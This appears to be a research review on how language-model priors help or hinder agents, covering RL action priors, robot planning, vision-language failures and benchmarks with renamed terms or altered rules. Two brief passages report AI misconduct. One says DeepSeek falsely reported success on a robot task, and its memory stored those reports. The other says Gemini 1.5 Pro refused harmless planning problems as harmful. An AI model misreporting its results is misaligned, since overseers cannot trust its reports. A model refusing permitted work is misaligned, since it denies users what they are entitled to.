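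The results again depended on how the prior was read out. One of the games, ALFWorld, simulates a household in text and gives the agent tasks such as putting a cellphone on an armchair. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 completed none of these tasks by itself when Yan and colleagues calculated the prior from the probability of each action's text. It completed 19% when they let it write freely and used a simple rule to match its answer to a permitted action.

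ALFWorld gives the agent a choice of up to 50 actions at each step and rewards it only for finishing the task. An ordinary Q-learning agent made little progress, while an agent that considered only five actions suggested by the language model learned much faster. The prior also helped in Frozen Lake, a grid game with four possible moves, although the language model couldn't solve that game by itself.

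The prior saved the most training data when the agent learned only from recorded games. In one cooking game, the agent had to chop a tomato and a lettuce and deliver a salad. A standard method for learning from recordings failed to deliver the salad after training on about 12,000 recorded steps, while the same method with the prior usually succeeded after about 1,200. With about 24,000 steps, the standard method also succeeded, and its average reward of 1.33 was higher than the best result with the prior, 1.19. Yan and colleagues didn't test the prior on datasets larger than about 4,000 steps, so these results show that it speeds up learning but not that it leads to a better final policy.

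They also tested whether the learned values work with other language models. They trained Q with suggestions from the 7-billion-parameter model, then let different models make the suggestions. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld on training tasks and new ones.

| Model making suggestions | Training tasks, model alone | Training tasks, with Q | New tasks, model alone | New tasks, with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
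| Qwen-1.5 4B | 0% | 35% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 19% | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 62% | 13% | 42% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 19% | 65% | 16% | 54% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 35% | 77% | 33% | 50% |

Q improved every model's results, including those of models it had not been trained with. A designer could therefore replace the language model with a better one without retraining the agent. But Q helped less on new tasks in every case. For the largest model, the gain fell from 42 points to 17, while the model alone did about equally well on both sets of tasks. With only 28 training tasks and 26 new ones, small differences in the table mean little.

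Giving the agent ten suggestions often worked better than five on the training tasks, because a longer list is more likely to include the best action. With fifteen, success usually fell, probably because the list included actions for which the agent had not learned reliable values. During training, the agent estimates future rewards using only the suggested actions, so it can't learn the value of an action the model never suggests.

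### Guiding a search

Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, use the language model's prior to guide a search. Before each move, the agent uses a learned world model to imagine the results of various sequences of actions, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It starts with a probability for each action, spends more of its simulations on sequences that look promising, and then favours the first move that it has explored most. PriorZero changes the starting probabilities for that first move:

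P(a) = (1 − α) · π_WM(a) + α · π_LM(a).

Here π_WM comes from the world model, π_LM comes from the language model, and α is 0.5. Because the formula adds the probabilities, an action that the language model gives zero probability keeps half of the probability that the world model gave it. Further into the search, only the world model's probabilities are used, because the imagined states there are lists of numbers with no text description to give the language model.

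In *Detective*, a text adventure, an agent kept walking north into a closet and south again, although the game stated that there was no reason to be there. In the hallway outside the closet, the world model gave north a probability of 0.59 and west 0.24, while the language model gave them 0.02 and 0.95. Weighting the two models equally gave about 0.31 for north and 0.60 for west, which directed the search out of the loop.

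Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, which has the same world model and search but no language model. They ran each method three times on each of four text adventures from the Jericho collection. In *Acorncourt* and *Omniquest*, PriorZero reached high scores much earlier. In *Detective*, UniZero did well at first, but PriorZero later overtook it. PriorZero also ended with a higher score in *Zork I*, a long game with many possible actions.

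On 18 levels of BabyAI, PriorZero earned an average reward of 0.82 and UniZero earned 0.79. Most of the benefit seems to come from one level, SynthLoc, where PriorZero earned 0.96 and UniZero earned nothing. That level alone adds 0.05 to PriorZero's average lead, more than the whole difference between the averages. SynthLoc's instructions use phrases such as "next to" and "to the left of", so the language model probably helped by understanding the instructions rather than by knowing what usually happens in rooms.

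PriorZero used a small language model, with 3 billion parameters for the text adventures and 7 billion for BabyAI. Training alternated between the world model and the language model, which learned to favour actions that led to better results than the world model had predicted. When Xiong and colleagues kept the language model fixed, it gave useful guidance early in training, but the agent's scores then levelled off and were poor even in *Detective*. Updating the language model from the very start was also harmful, because the world model's estimates were still mostly noise, and the agent failed completely in *Zork I*. They ran each of these variants only once, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

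Yan and colleagues got good results with a fixed language model, and the way the two methods combine probabilities may explain part of the difference. In the formula with exp(Q/β), a large enough difference in Q can outweigh almost any preference in the prior. PriorZero's mixture always takes half of the starting probability from the language model, however much the world model has learned, so a mistaken preference keeps diverting the search unless the language model improves. To keep the language model fixed, a designer could try reducing α during training.

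The search was essential. On several BabyAI levels with many rooms or steps, the trained language model alone scored almost zero, while the full system scored at least 0.90. Xiong and colleagues tried an agent without the search in two text adventures, and it failed in both.

Most of these action priors still depend on text. *LaGO* (2026) notes that methods like that of Yan and colleagues work only with text or a small set of discrete actions. Even in the BabyAI experiments, a program first described the grid in words and offered choices such as "go to red ball 1", then worked out the individual movements. A robot arm has to choose exact positions and forces from a continuous range, and a language model can't easily assign a probability to each of them.

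## Turning environments into words and words into actions

Every method described so far has to turn the agent's observations into a form that a language model can read, and then turn the model's judgement into behaviour. Researchers often make one or both of these steps easy, for example by taking descriptions straight from a simulator's internal data. In a real kitchen, an agent with sound common sense can still fail because a description left out an important fact or because the robot couldn't carry out a sensible instruction.

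### Putting a mug on a shelf

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, had language models control a simulated robot in a small home. One instruction was to put all the objects away on a shelf, by which the researchers meant a mug, a box and a cube. The model looked around by calling a function that returned the robot's location and a list of nearby objects with their positions. It acted by calling other functions, such as one for grabbing a named object, and ordinary software calculated how to move the robot's base and arm.

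The first translation reduces the scene to types and positions. For a real mug, an entry such as "mug, on the kitchen table" would leave out which way the handle points and whether there is tea inside. Many of the models also tried to put the home's large television on the shelf. They presumably had enough common sense to leave a television where it is, but the instruction included the word "all", and the description gave them little reason to treat it differently from the mug.

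Turning words into actions requires adding information. "Grab the mug" doesn't specify where the fingers go, how hard to squeeze, or that a full mug should stay upright. The simulator avoided these problems because objects attached to the arm as soon as it was close enough. A real robot needs another program or a trained network to supply the details, because people rarely write them down. Du and colleagues give fine manipulation as an example of behaviour that language may be unable to express.

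### Training a captioner

ELLM can only reward an agent for things its captions mention. In Crafter, the state captioner doesn't count the objects in view or identify rows, so an agent couldn't have practised planting two plants in a row, one of the later tasks. Still, with every exploration method Du and colleagues compared, agents that received both the picture and its caption explored better than agents that received only the picture.

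To test how well ELLM works with imperfect captions, Du and colleagues trained a transition captioner on 847 human-written and 900 synthetic descriptions. A fixed image model turned the pictures before and after an action into embeddings. A small trained network converted these into input for GPT-2, an early language model, which generated a sentence such as "You built a sword out of wood." Because these sentences varied more than the simulator's captions, the researchers lowered the reward's similarity threshold to 0.5.

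With the captioner, the reward missed only 11% of achievements on average. Many of the misses were for chopping grass, which it never registered. People had described that action by its result, collecting a sapling, and the similarity measure didn't connect this with the goal "chop grass". False rewards were much more common, especially between goals that shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". For example, a caption about a wood sword could earn the agent a reward for a wood pickaxe it had never made.

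Over three training runs, ELLM performed worse with the trained captioner but still relatively well. The test was easier than a real one would be, because the captioner also received the simulator's record of changes in the inventory and the visible objects, and Du and colleagues used its captions only for actions that had succeeded. A robot with only a camera would also have to tell whether it had put the mug on the shelf or dropped it behind the shelf. Du and colleagues warn that in some environments, training a captioner may take more work than collecting demonstrations or writing a reward by hand.

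### When the model reads the image itself

Many current models accept images, so a designer can leave out the captioner and give the model the image directly. But models often reason less well from an image than from the same content in words. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with matching pictures, and accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one picture and by about 20 with more. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the longer input didn't cause the drop. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of spatial puzzles from text alone, but only 2.8% when it also received a picture of each puzzle.

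Errors in reading the image explain only some of this. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), models could accurately copy out the text of mathematics problems shown as images, yet they solved fewer of them than when given the problems as text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to models being much less likely to reason step by step when the input is an image. Training a model on the images paired with its own reasoning from the text versions closed the gap. A designer who can't retrain the model could ask it to describe the image first and then reason from the description.

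A model's common sense can also interfere with what it reports seeing. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models to count that part. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, so most of these errors came from the prior rather than trouble counting.

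The models did worst when a part was missing. They gave the usual number of parts for about two thirds of such images, compared with 22% to 36% of images with extra parts. A robot that relies on such a model might reach for the handle of a mug whose handle has broken off. Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised accuracy by just 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason at length raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that the models' activations contained some of the visual evidence needed for the right answer, but the models paid less attention to the relevant parts of the image when they answered incorrectly.

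### Games rewritten as short strings

If images make reasoning harder, a model may score low on a visual test even if it can work out the rules. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this with puzzles in the style of ARC, where the solver infers a rule from a few example images and applies it to a new one. They had a model describe each image in words without seeing the others, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. The model then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions, and did significantly better than when it had only the images. After reading the models' reasoning, they attributed about 80% of the failures to perception errors.

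*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids whose rules and goal the player must discover without instructions. It rewrote five of the public games, keeping their logic as far as possible but replacing the grid with a short string of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. It took a median of 24 steps per level and a mean of 29, while people took a median of 23 and a mean of 47. People therefore no longer had the advantage in efficiency that they had on the original games.

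This suggests that much of the difficulty of the originals, at least for Gemini, lies in seeing the grid and reasoning about space, as it seems able to handle the underlying rules. But the rewritten games are not exact equivalents. Some of the logic in ARC-AGI-3 is itself spatial, so the rewriting may have removed part of the puzzle. Whoever writes the string also decides which features of the picture matter, which a player of the original has to discover.

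The step counts are weaker evidence than the cleared levels because they come from the best human play and the best Gemini run on each game, and the Gemini runs used two different harnesses. The change of format may also have made people play worse, which could explain some of their lost advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that ARC puzzles become far harder for people when written as rows of numbers.

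Text doesn't make every game easy, either. The main DiG-bench test has 70 original games, also written as short strings. In one, the player can turn the letter "n" into a bridge and has to discover that standing on a "~" makes the bridge three times as long. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 and Claude Opus 5, the best model tested on the full set, beat 50. When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules, without advice on strategy, it beat 69. So Gemini could read these games and plan in them, and it had failed mostly because it didn't know the rules.

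### Plans that don't fit the body

Once a model has an adequate description, it still has to produce steps that a robot can carry out. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The model wrote a complete plan, and a program carried it out step by step while tracking details such as what the robot was holding and which surfaces had touched raw meat. Some mistakes broke the rules for an action and showed up immediately. The program found others, which the paper calls latent failures, only when it checked the state of the kitchen at the end.

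| What the plan gets wrong | Example | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's physical limits | Grabbing an egg while holding a bowl | Immediately |
| The current state of things | Opening a refrigerator that is already open | Immediately |
| What an object can do | Chopping a liquid | Immediately |
| What exists in the kitchen | Using a product that isn't there | Immediately |
| How effects spread | Cutting vegetables on a board used for raw chicken | At the end |
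| Steps that recipes leave out | Cracking an egg without washing its dirty shell | At the end |
| What to do after the main goal | Serving the food with the oven still on | At the end |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the most plans without any failure, 17 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 11. Three open models each wrote one or none. This standard is strict because tasks involve about 27 actions on average and a single error fails the whole plan. Some errors, such as opening a refrigerator that is already open, would hardly matter for a real robot. But between 29% and 56% of plans, depending on the model, had a latent failure, and most of these failures were irreversible, such as bacteria getting into a salad.

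The most common immediate failure was ignoring the robot's physical limits, especially that it can hold only one object at a time. The prompt included this rule, but the models failed to apply it while writing a long plan.

In a second condition, the prompt included an instruction to check before each step what the robot was holding, whether the action was possible and whether it created a hazard. GPT-5.4 then wrote 54 plans without a failure and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 52. Both models also did more reasoning in this condition, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement. The new prompt listed specific hazards too, including using one board for raw meat and vegetables, which could have supplied some of the missing common sense. It added no information about the rule on holding one object, which was in both prompts.

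Feedback from the environment helped with only some mistakes. When GPT-5.4 used ReAct and received an update after every action, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Trying to grab an egg with a full hand fails at once, but putting lettuce on a contaminated board produces no immediate sign of a mistake. Replanning also added actions, which gave the model more chances to make latent mistakes.

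The robot with the mug faced the same limit. After it cleared the objects away, Shaji and colleagues asked it to swap the mug and the cube, which requires putting one of them down elsewhere first. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 of its runs, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5% of its runs, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2% and GPT-4.1 in 44.4%. These are 2025 models, and the DeepSeek and Qwen versions were compressed, which can lower performance. Some runs instead failed because the model treated the task as already done and did not start it. DeepSeek reported success every time, even when it had failed. The system saved these reports as memories for later attempts, so a false report could mislead the robot again.

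### Knowledge that doesn't reach the arm

An agent can make the same mistake because it lacks a prior or because it fails to apply one, and the two causes need different remedies. A model that hasn't learned that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board needs more training or a sentence in the prompt. If it has learned this but still cuts lettuce on the same board, it needs something that makes it apply the fact at the right moment, such as a check before each step. Researchers can often tell the two causes apart in a language model by asking it about the fact directly, as Wu and colleagues did with the impossible requests in SaliTrap. This is harder with a vision-language-action model, because it outputs movements.

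*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) solved this by having seven such models answer questions with a simulated robot arm. Two pictures lie on a table, and the instruction describes one of them. The model answers by moving a cube onto the picture it chooses. The movement takes little skill, and random choice would be right half the time. The researchers adapted 1,720 questions from existing tests of vision-language models and asked each one twice, swapping the pictures the second time.

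The table compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model that became OpenVLA after training on robot data. Prismatic answered in words when asked whether it could see the described picture and where it was. Magma, another vision-language-action model, was trained on both robot data and ordinary image-and-text tasks.

| Category | Prismatic, in words | OpenVLA, by moving the cube | Magma, by moving the cube |
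|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 94% |
| Time | 96% | 49% | 77% |
| Living things | 82% | 52% | 77% |
| Traffic | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 51% |

Like OpenVLA, most of the other models did well on colour and chose almost at random in most other categories. These results are only roughly comparable with answers in words. PaliGemma, the model π0 was built from, scored 47% on colour when answering in words, while π0 scored 86% by moving the cube. It seems more likely that the questions in words failed to bring out what PaliGemma had learned about colour than that π0 learned colours from robot data.

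Kachaev and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the right answer in categories such as emotion and counting. In the part of OpenVLA that processes images and language, the best probes were correct about 69% of the time, although the robot's choices in these categories were no better than chance. The probes' accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the layers that produce movement. So OpenVLA still contains some of the relevant knowledge, but its actions don't reflect it. Probes in the part of π0 that generates actions reached only 55% accuracy.

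One likely cause is the robot training itself. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) reports that models largely lose their original image and language abilities when trained further on robot demonstrations, and proposes restoring them by merging the parameters of the original and further-trained models. Magma's results suggest that continuing ordinary image-and-text training alongside the robot training also helps, though Magma differs from OpenVLA in other ways.

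A robot may choose the right object and still fail to move it. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation. A version of π0 fine-tuned for the test brought the gripper close to the correct object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. When the object to be moved was of a kind absent from the fine-tuning data, the gripper still approached it in 93.8% of attempts, and the task succeeded about as often as with familiar objects.

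However, many of these scenes contained only the object and the place to put it, so approaching the right object took little knowledge. Instructions that called for common sense were a better test. In one, the robot had to pick up a box of orange juice while an orange lay nearby. On such tasks, π0 approached the right object in 89.5% of attempts when there were no distracting objects, but in only 38.9% when there were.

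A later paper, *π0.5* (2025), tests more directly how much knowledge from the Web helps a robot. It reports trials in three real homes that were not in the training data, where the robot put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, among other tasks. It also compares versions of the model trained without some of the data, using mock homes. Leaving out the Web data, which consisted of captions, questions about images and the locations of objects, made no statistically significant difference to performance on whole tasks. Performance was much worse without data from other robots.

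Without the Web data, though, the robot did significantly worse at choosing and placing named objects of a kind it had never handled. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) likewise found that adding image-and-text data helped robots recognise unseen objects and perform unseen tasks better. Knowledge from the Web seems to help a robot identify an unfamiliar object, while experience with many robots and rooms does more to help it complete the task.

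Web data also helped π0.5 choose its next step, such as picking up a pillow when the instruction was to clean the bedroom. The developers tested other ways of choosing steps with the same movement system. GPT-4, given a description of the task and a list of common steps but no training on robot data, produced the worst results, though current models would probably do better. π0.5 also did better than a human expert who chose the steps. GPT-4 could surely describe how to tidy a bedroom, but a good choice of step also depends on what this particular robot can do from where it stands. SayCan had to learn that separately, while π0.5 learned it from the robot's own data.

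## Environments with changed names or changed rules

An agent that makes tea in an unfamiliar kitchen may be working out what each object does, or it may be following a routine for similar-looking kitchens. Researchers can investigate this by keeping a task's structure the same, changing how the environment looks or responds to actions, and measuring how much worse the agent does.

Changing only names or appearances leaves the structure as it was. If f gives each state a new description and g gives each action a new name, the new transition function T′ satisfies

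T′(f(s′) | f(s), g(a)) = T(s′ | s, a),

and the rewards correspond in the same way. Every plan that works in the original environment then has a counterpart of the same length in the renamed one. An agent with no prior should do equally well in both, so a loss suggests that the agent was relying on the names. When the rules change instead, as with the kettle that freezes water, T itself is different and the agent's dynamics prior is false.

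There are three main explanations for a drop in an agent's performance after names or rules change. First, the prior may no longer fit, either because it is wrong for the new rules or because the agent can't tell which objects it applies to. Second, the agent may have been using familiar words or pictures to recall a memorised solution, without having the general skill it seemed to have. Third, the changed version may be harder for anyone, for example because random strings are easy to mix up, in which case the drop isn't evidence about common sense.

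### People without their usual cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had people play a browser game in which a small figure must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The players received no information about the goal. Each version of the game had 120 new players and kept the same layout and shortest route.

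| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings hidden: objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden: empty space resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings reversed: dangers look like treats | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
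| Affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meanings hidden, and the real objects sit among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

With plain blocks, players took more than twice as long as in the original game, partly because they no longer knew what to aim for. Nearly everyone in the original fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so with plain blocks. Reversing the meanings, so that the monster looked like a coin and the ladders like fire, added another 1.8 minutes. That difference roughly measures how much more a wrong prior slows players than a missing one does.

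The most useful priors were very general. One was the assumption that anything that stands out is worth visiting. When decoy blocks made that assumption useless, players' time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Players coped better with disguised platforms and ladders if they could learn what one ladder looked like and then spot the others. When no two looked alike, their time rose from 4.7 to 7.6 minutes.

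Dubey and colleagues therefore rank the expectation about objects first, then the one about similarity, then meanings and affordances, and finally knowledge of how to handle particular objects. Infants seem to acquire these priors in about the same order. But the ranking depends on how drastic each change was, and the altered key presses affected only ladders. Turning the game on its side so that things fell sideways raised players' time to only about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

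Hiding everything at once slowed players more than the separate changes would suggest. The decoys added 5.9 minutes to the original time and the dissimilar platforms added 5.8, so the hardest version would have taken 13.5 minutes if the effects added up. Players presumably make up for one missing cue by using another. In the hardest version their routes were almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. This version resembles the ARC-AGI-3 games in having so few familiar cues.

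To check whether the altered games were harder for any player, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on smaller versions. It needed about four million actions to solve a small game that people finished in about 3,000. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the agent, so these changes probably hurt people by making their priors unusable. When nothing looked alike, the agent took almost twice as long. The researchers attribute this to its type of neural network, which tends by design to treat similar patches of an image alike, but that version may also have been harder for any player. Memorised solutions can't explain any of the human results, because the researchers designed the game for the study.

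A prior can also make people explore too little. In another small game, the screen showed a robot and a princess, and the empty space contained further, hidden rewards. The 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Planning problems in disguise

For language models, the best-known test of this kind uses Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into specified stacks. Mystery Blocksworld consists of the same problems with misleading names. In the version described in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome" and unstacking becomes "feast". A block on top of another "craves" it.

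*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a block-stacking problem with its usual terms renamed. Block b starts on top of block c, which is written as "b craves c", and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c (take b off c), succumb b (put b down), attack c (pick c up), and overcome c onto b (stack c on b). The prompt defines when each action is possible and what it changes, so a solver can find the plan without knowing that the problem is about blocks.

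Early models failed almost all the disguised problems. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of those in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that its developers kept updating, and 2% when random names replaced the misleading ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but that none reached 5% on the disguised ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain". When the researchers put a translation of the disguised names into the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10%, compared with about 35% of the plain problems. Not knowing what the words stood for therefore explained only a small part of its failure.

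Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. If false associations had caused most of the drop, random strings should have been easier than misleading words. However, the prompts for the random strings had a different format, so the comparison isn't exact.

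Newer models have nearly solved the original test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash had an average success rate of about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%, and its results differed widely between the sets.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and then replaced every name with a random string. For comparison, they ran Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that had won an international competition.

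| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

In this comparison, the models that solved more tasks with ordinary names also lost a smaller share of them when the names changed. Even the best of these models is now outdated, so current models may lose less.

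The planning program's results confirm that the renamed tasks have the same structure, but not that they are as easy to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the random strings and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may account for some of its failures. People also needed more time for the disguised game.

Memorised solutions are less likely to explain Gemini's remaining success. The tasks were new, although the model could have remembered a general strategy, such as putting all the blocks on the table before building. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, such as Sokoban, a box-pushing game, even without the usual words. But it lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in those it never recognised. If it had depended on recognising the domain, it should have lost more in the unrecognised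 ones.

Renaming can also cause failures that have little to do with planning. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with increasing shares of the names replaced. The model solved 27 with the ordinary names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. It never refused, and the extra failures came from badly formed or impossible actions. The study counted any action outside the new vocabulary as a failure. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a language model trained for planning that kept using the original Blocksworld actions on disguised problems, often in a sequence that would have worked. Strict scoring would mark such a plan wrong even though the model had captured the problem's structure.

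### Familiar tasks with new conventions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of familiar tasks rather than the names, and stated the new rules in the prompt. In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8, so 25 + 16 is 42 instead of 41, but the method of adding and carrying stays the same. They also asked simpler questions to check that the model understood the change, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. The table shows the results for GPT-4 when prompted to think step by step.

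| Task | Change | Normal version | Altered version | Check on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting what a program outputs | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Placing three objects on a map | Directions rotated by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |

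Random guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no useful grasp of the altered game, although it knew where the pieces started. The checks make it unlikely that the model had missed the instruction.

Difficulty alone can't explain the lower scores on the altered tasks, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks may be somewhat harder in themselves. PaLM 2, an otherwise weaker model, placed all the objects correctly 91% of the time on the rotated map and 84% on the normal one. GPT-4 did better in base 16 (74%) than in base 11 (57%), although base 16 has more unfamiliar digits. Base 16 is common in computing texts, so this result suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on calculations it had often seen.

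With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%, so its general skill was better than the first results suggested. It seems that GPT-4 could already carry digits in other bases but often used base 10 unless the prompt showed the method.

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tried to change the rules of a task without changing its difficulty. Models read a short commentary on a football shoot-out and named the winner. In some versions, a team scored by missing the net, the lowest score won, or the players shot the net into the ball. Each version required only counting a few shots. Models trained to reason before answering, such as DeepSeek R1, got everything right, while other models averaged around 90% and were more sensitive to changes in the rules. Since the counting is so easy, the most likely reason for their errors is that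 the usual rules of football still influenced their answers.

A model can also give a memorised answer when ordinary common sense would be enough. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which only requires counting the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

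So the altered riddles were easier for people, and no rule of the everyday world had changed. A model might still fail because it treats anything that sounds like a riddle as a trick question. To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail the altered version. This suggests that the failures come at least partly from memorised answers. However, none of the models used extended reasoning, and the football results suggest that reasoning might help.

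The same tendency could lead an agent to follow a routine that suits a typical kitchen but not the one it is in. If the designer knows what is different, describing it in the prompt may help. An agent whose environment changes while it is working has to detect the change from its own experience.

### Using an earlier solution in a new room

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent gains from knowing a similar environment. Each environment is a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the agent moves two levers and then tries the door. It has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that open the door.

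Each room has one of two structures. In one, the agent has to move a particular lever first, and then any of three others will work. In the other, it can start with any of three levers, but the next one is always the same. The levers in a new room of the same kind have different positions, colours and labels, so the agent can't reuse the old combinations. But if it recognises the structure, it can infer a lot about the other two combinations from the first one that works.

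Xiang and colleagues did 30 runs per model on each structure, both without any earlier solutions and with all three solutions from another room in the prompt. They took the human results from an experiment published in 2018. The table shows the average number of attempts when the models received the room as text.

| Player | Without earlier knowledge | With earlier knowledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
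| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |

Gemini was the only model whose overall change was statistically significant. All the models except DeepSeek needed significantly fewer attempts than people when they started without earlier knowledge, and Gemini always found all three solutions, compared with 65% of people. The models therefore had no general weakness at exploring such rooms.

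People and models differed mainly in when the earlier knowledge helped them. People found their first solution after an average of 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, while no model improved significantly on its first solution. For the second solution, Gemini needed 1.1 attempts, compared with 3.3 without the earlier room, and DeepSeek needed 5.6 instead of 7.5. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract structure into a new room, while models have to connect it to particular levers before they can use it.

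The experiment controls well for some of the other explanations. The rules stayed the same, so knowledge of the structure was still correct, and the new rooms were no harder than those in the comparison. Memorised combinations would not have helped, although GPT-5.2 may have wasted attempts on them.

But people had played in earlier rooms, while the models had only read the solutions. Playing also teaches how the levers and the door respond, which would speed up the first solution even for a player who hadn't noticed the structure. And a player who knows that one lever unlocks three others still has to find that lever. Most of the benefit of knowing the structure should therefore come after the first success, as it did for Gemini, whose average of 1.1 attempts is close to the minimum of one. A fairer comparison would let the models play in the earlier room and keep a record of what happened.

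## Games with no instructions and little familiar content

Even with new labels, the rooms in the lever experiment contained levers and a door, and the player knew the door should open. ARC-AGI-3, the set of coloured grid games mentioned earlier, removes these clues too. The ARC Prize Foundation released its 135 hand-made games in March 2026. The best language models scored below 1% when the test came out, and one scored 100% in November. Part of that rise came from the models and part from the software around them, which determines how much a model can remember of what it has already worked out.

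### What the player sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours on each turn. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The games have codes such as ls20 instead of titles, because a title could give away what the game is about.

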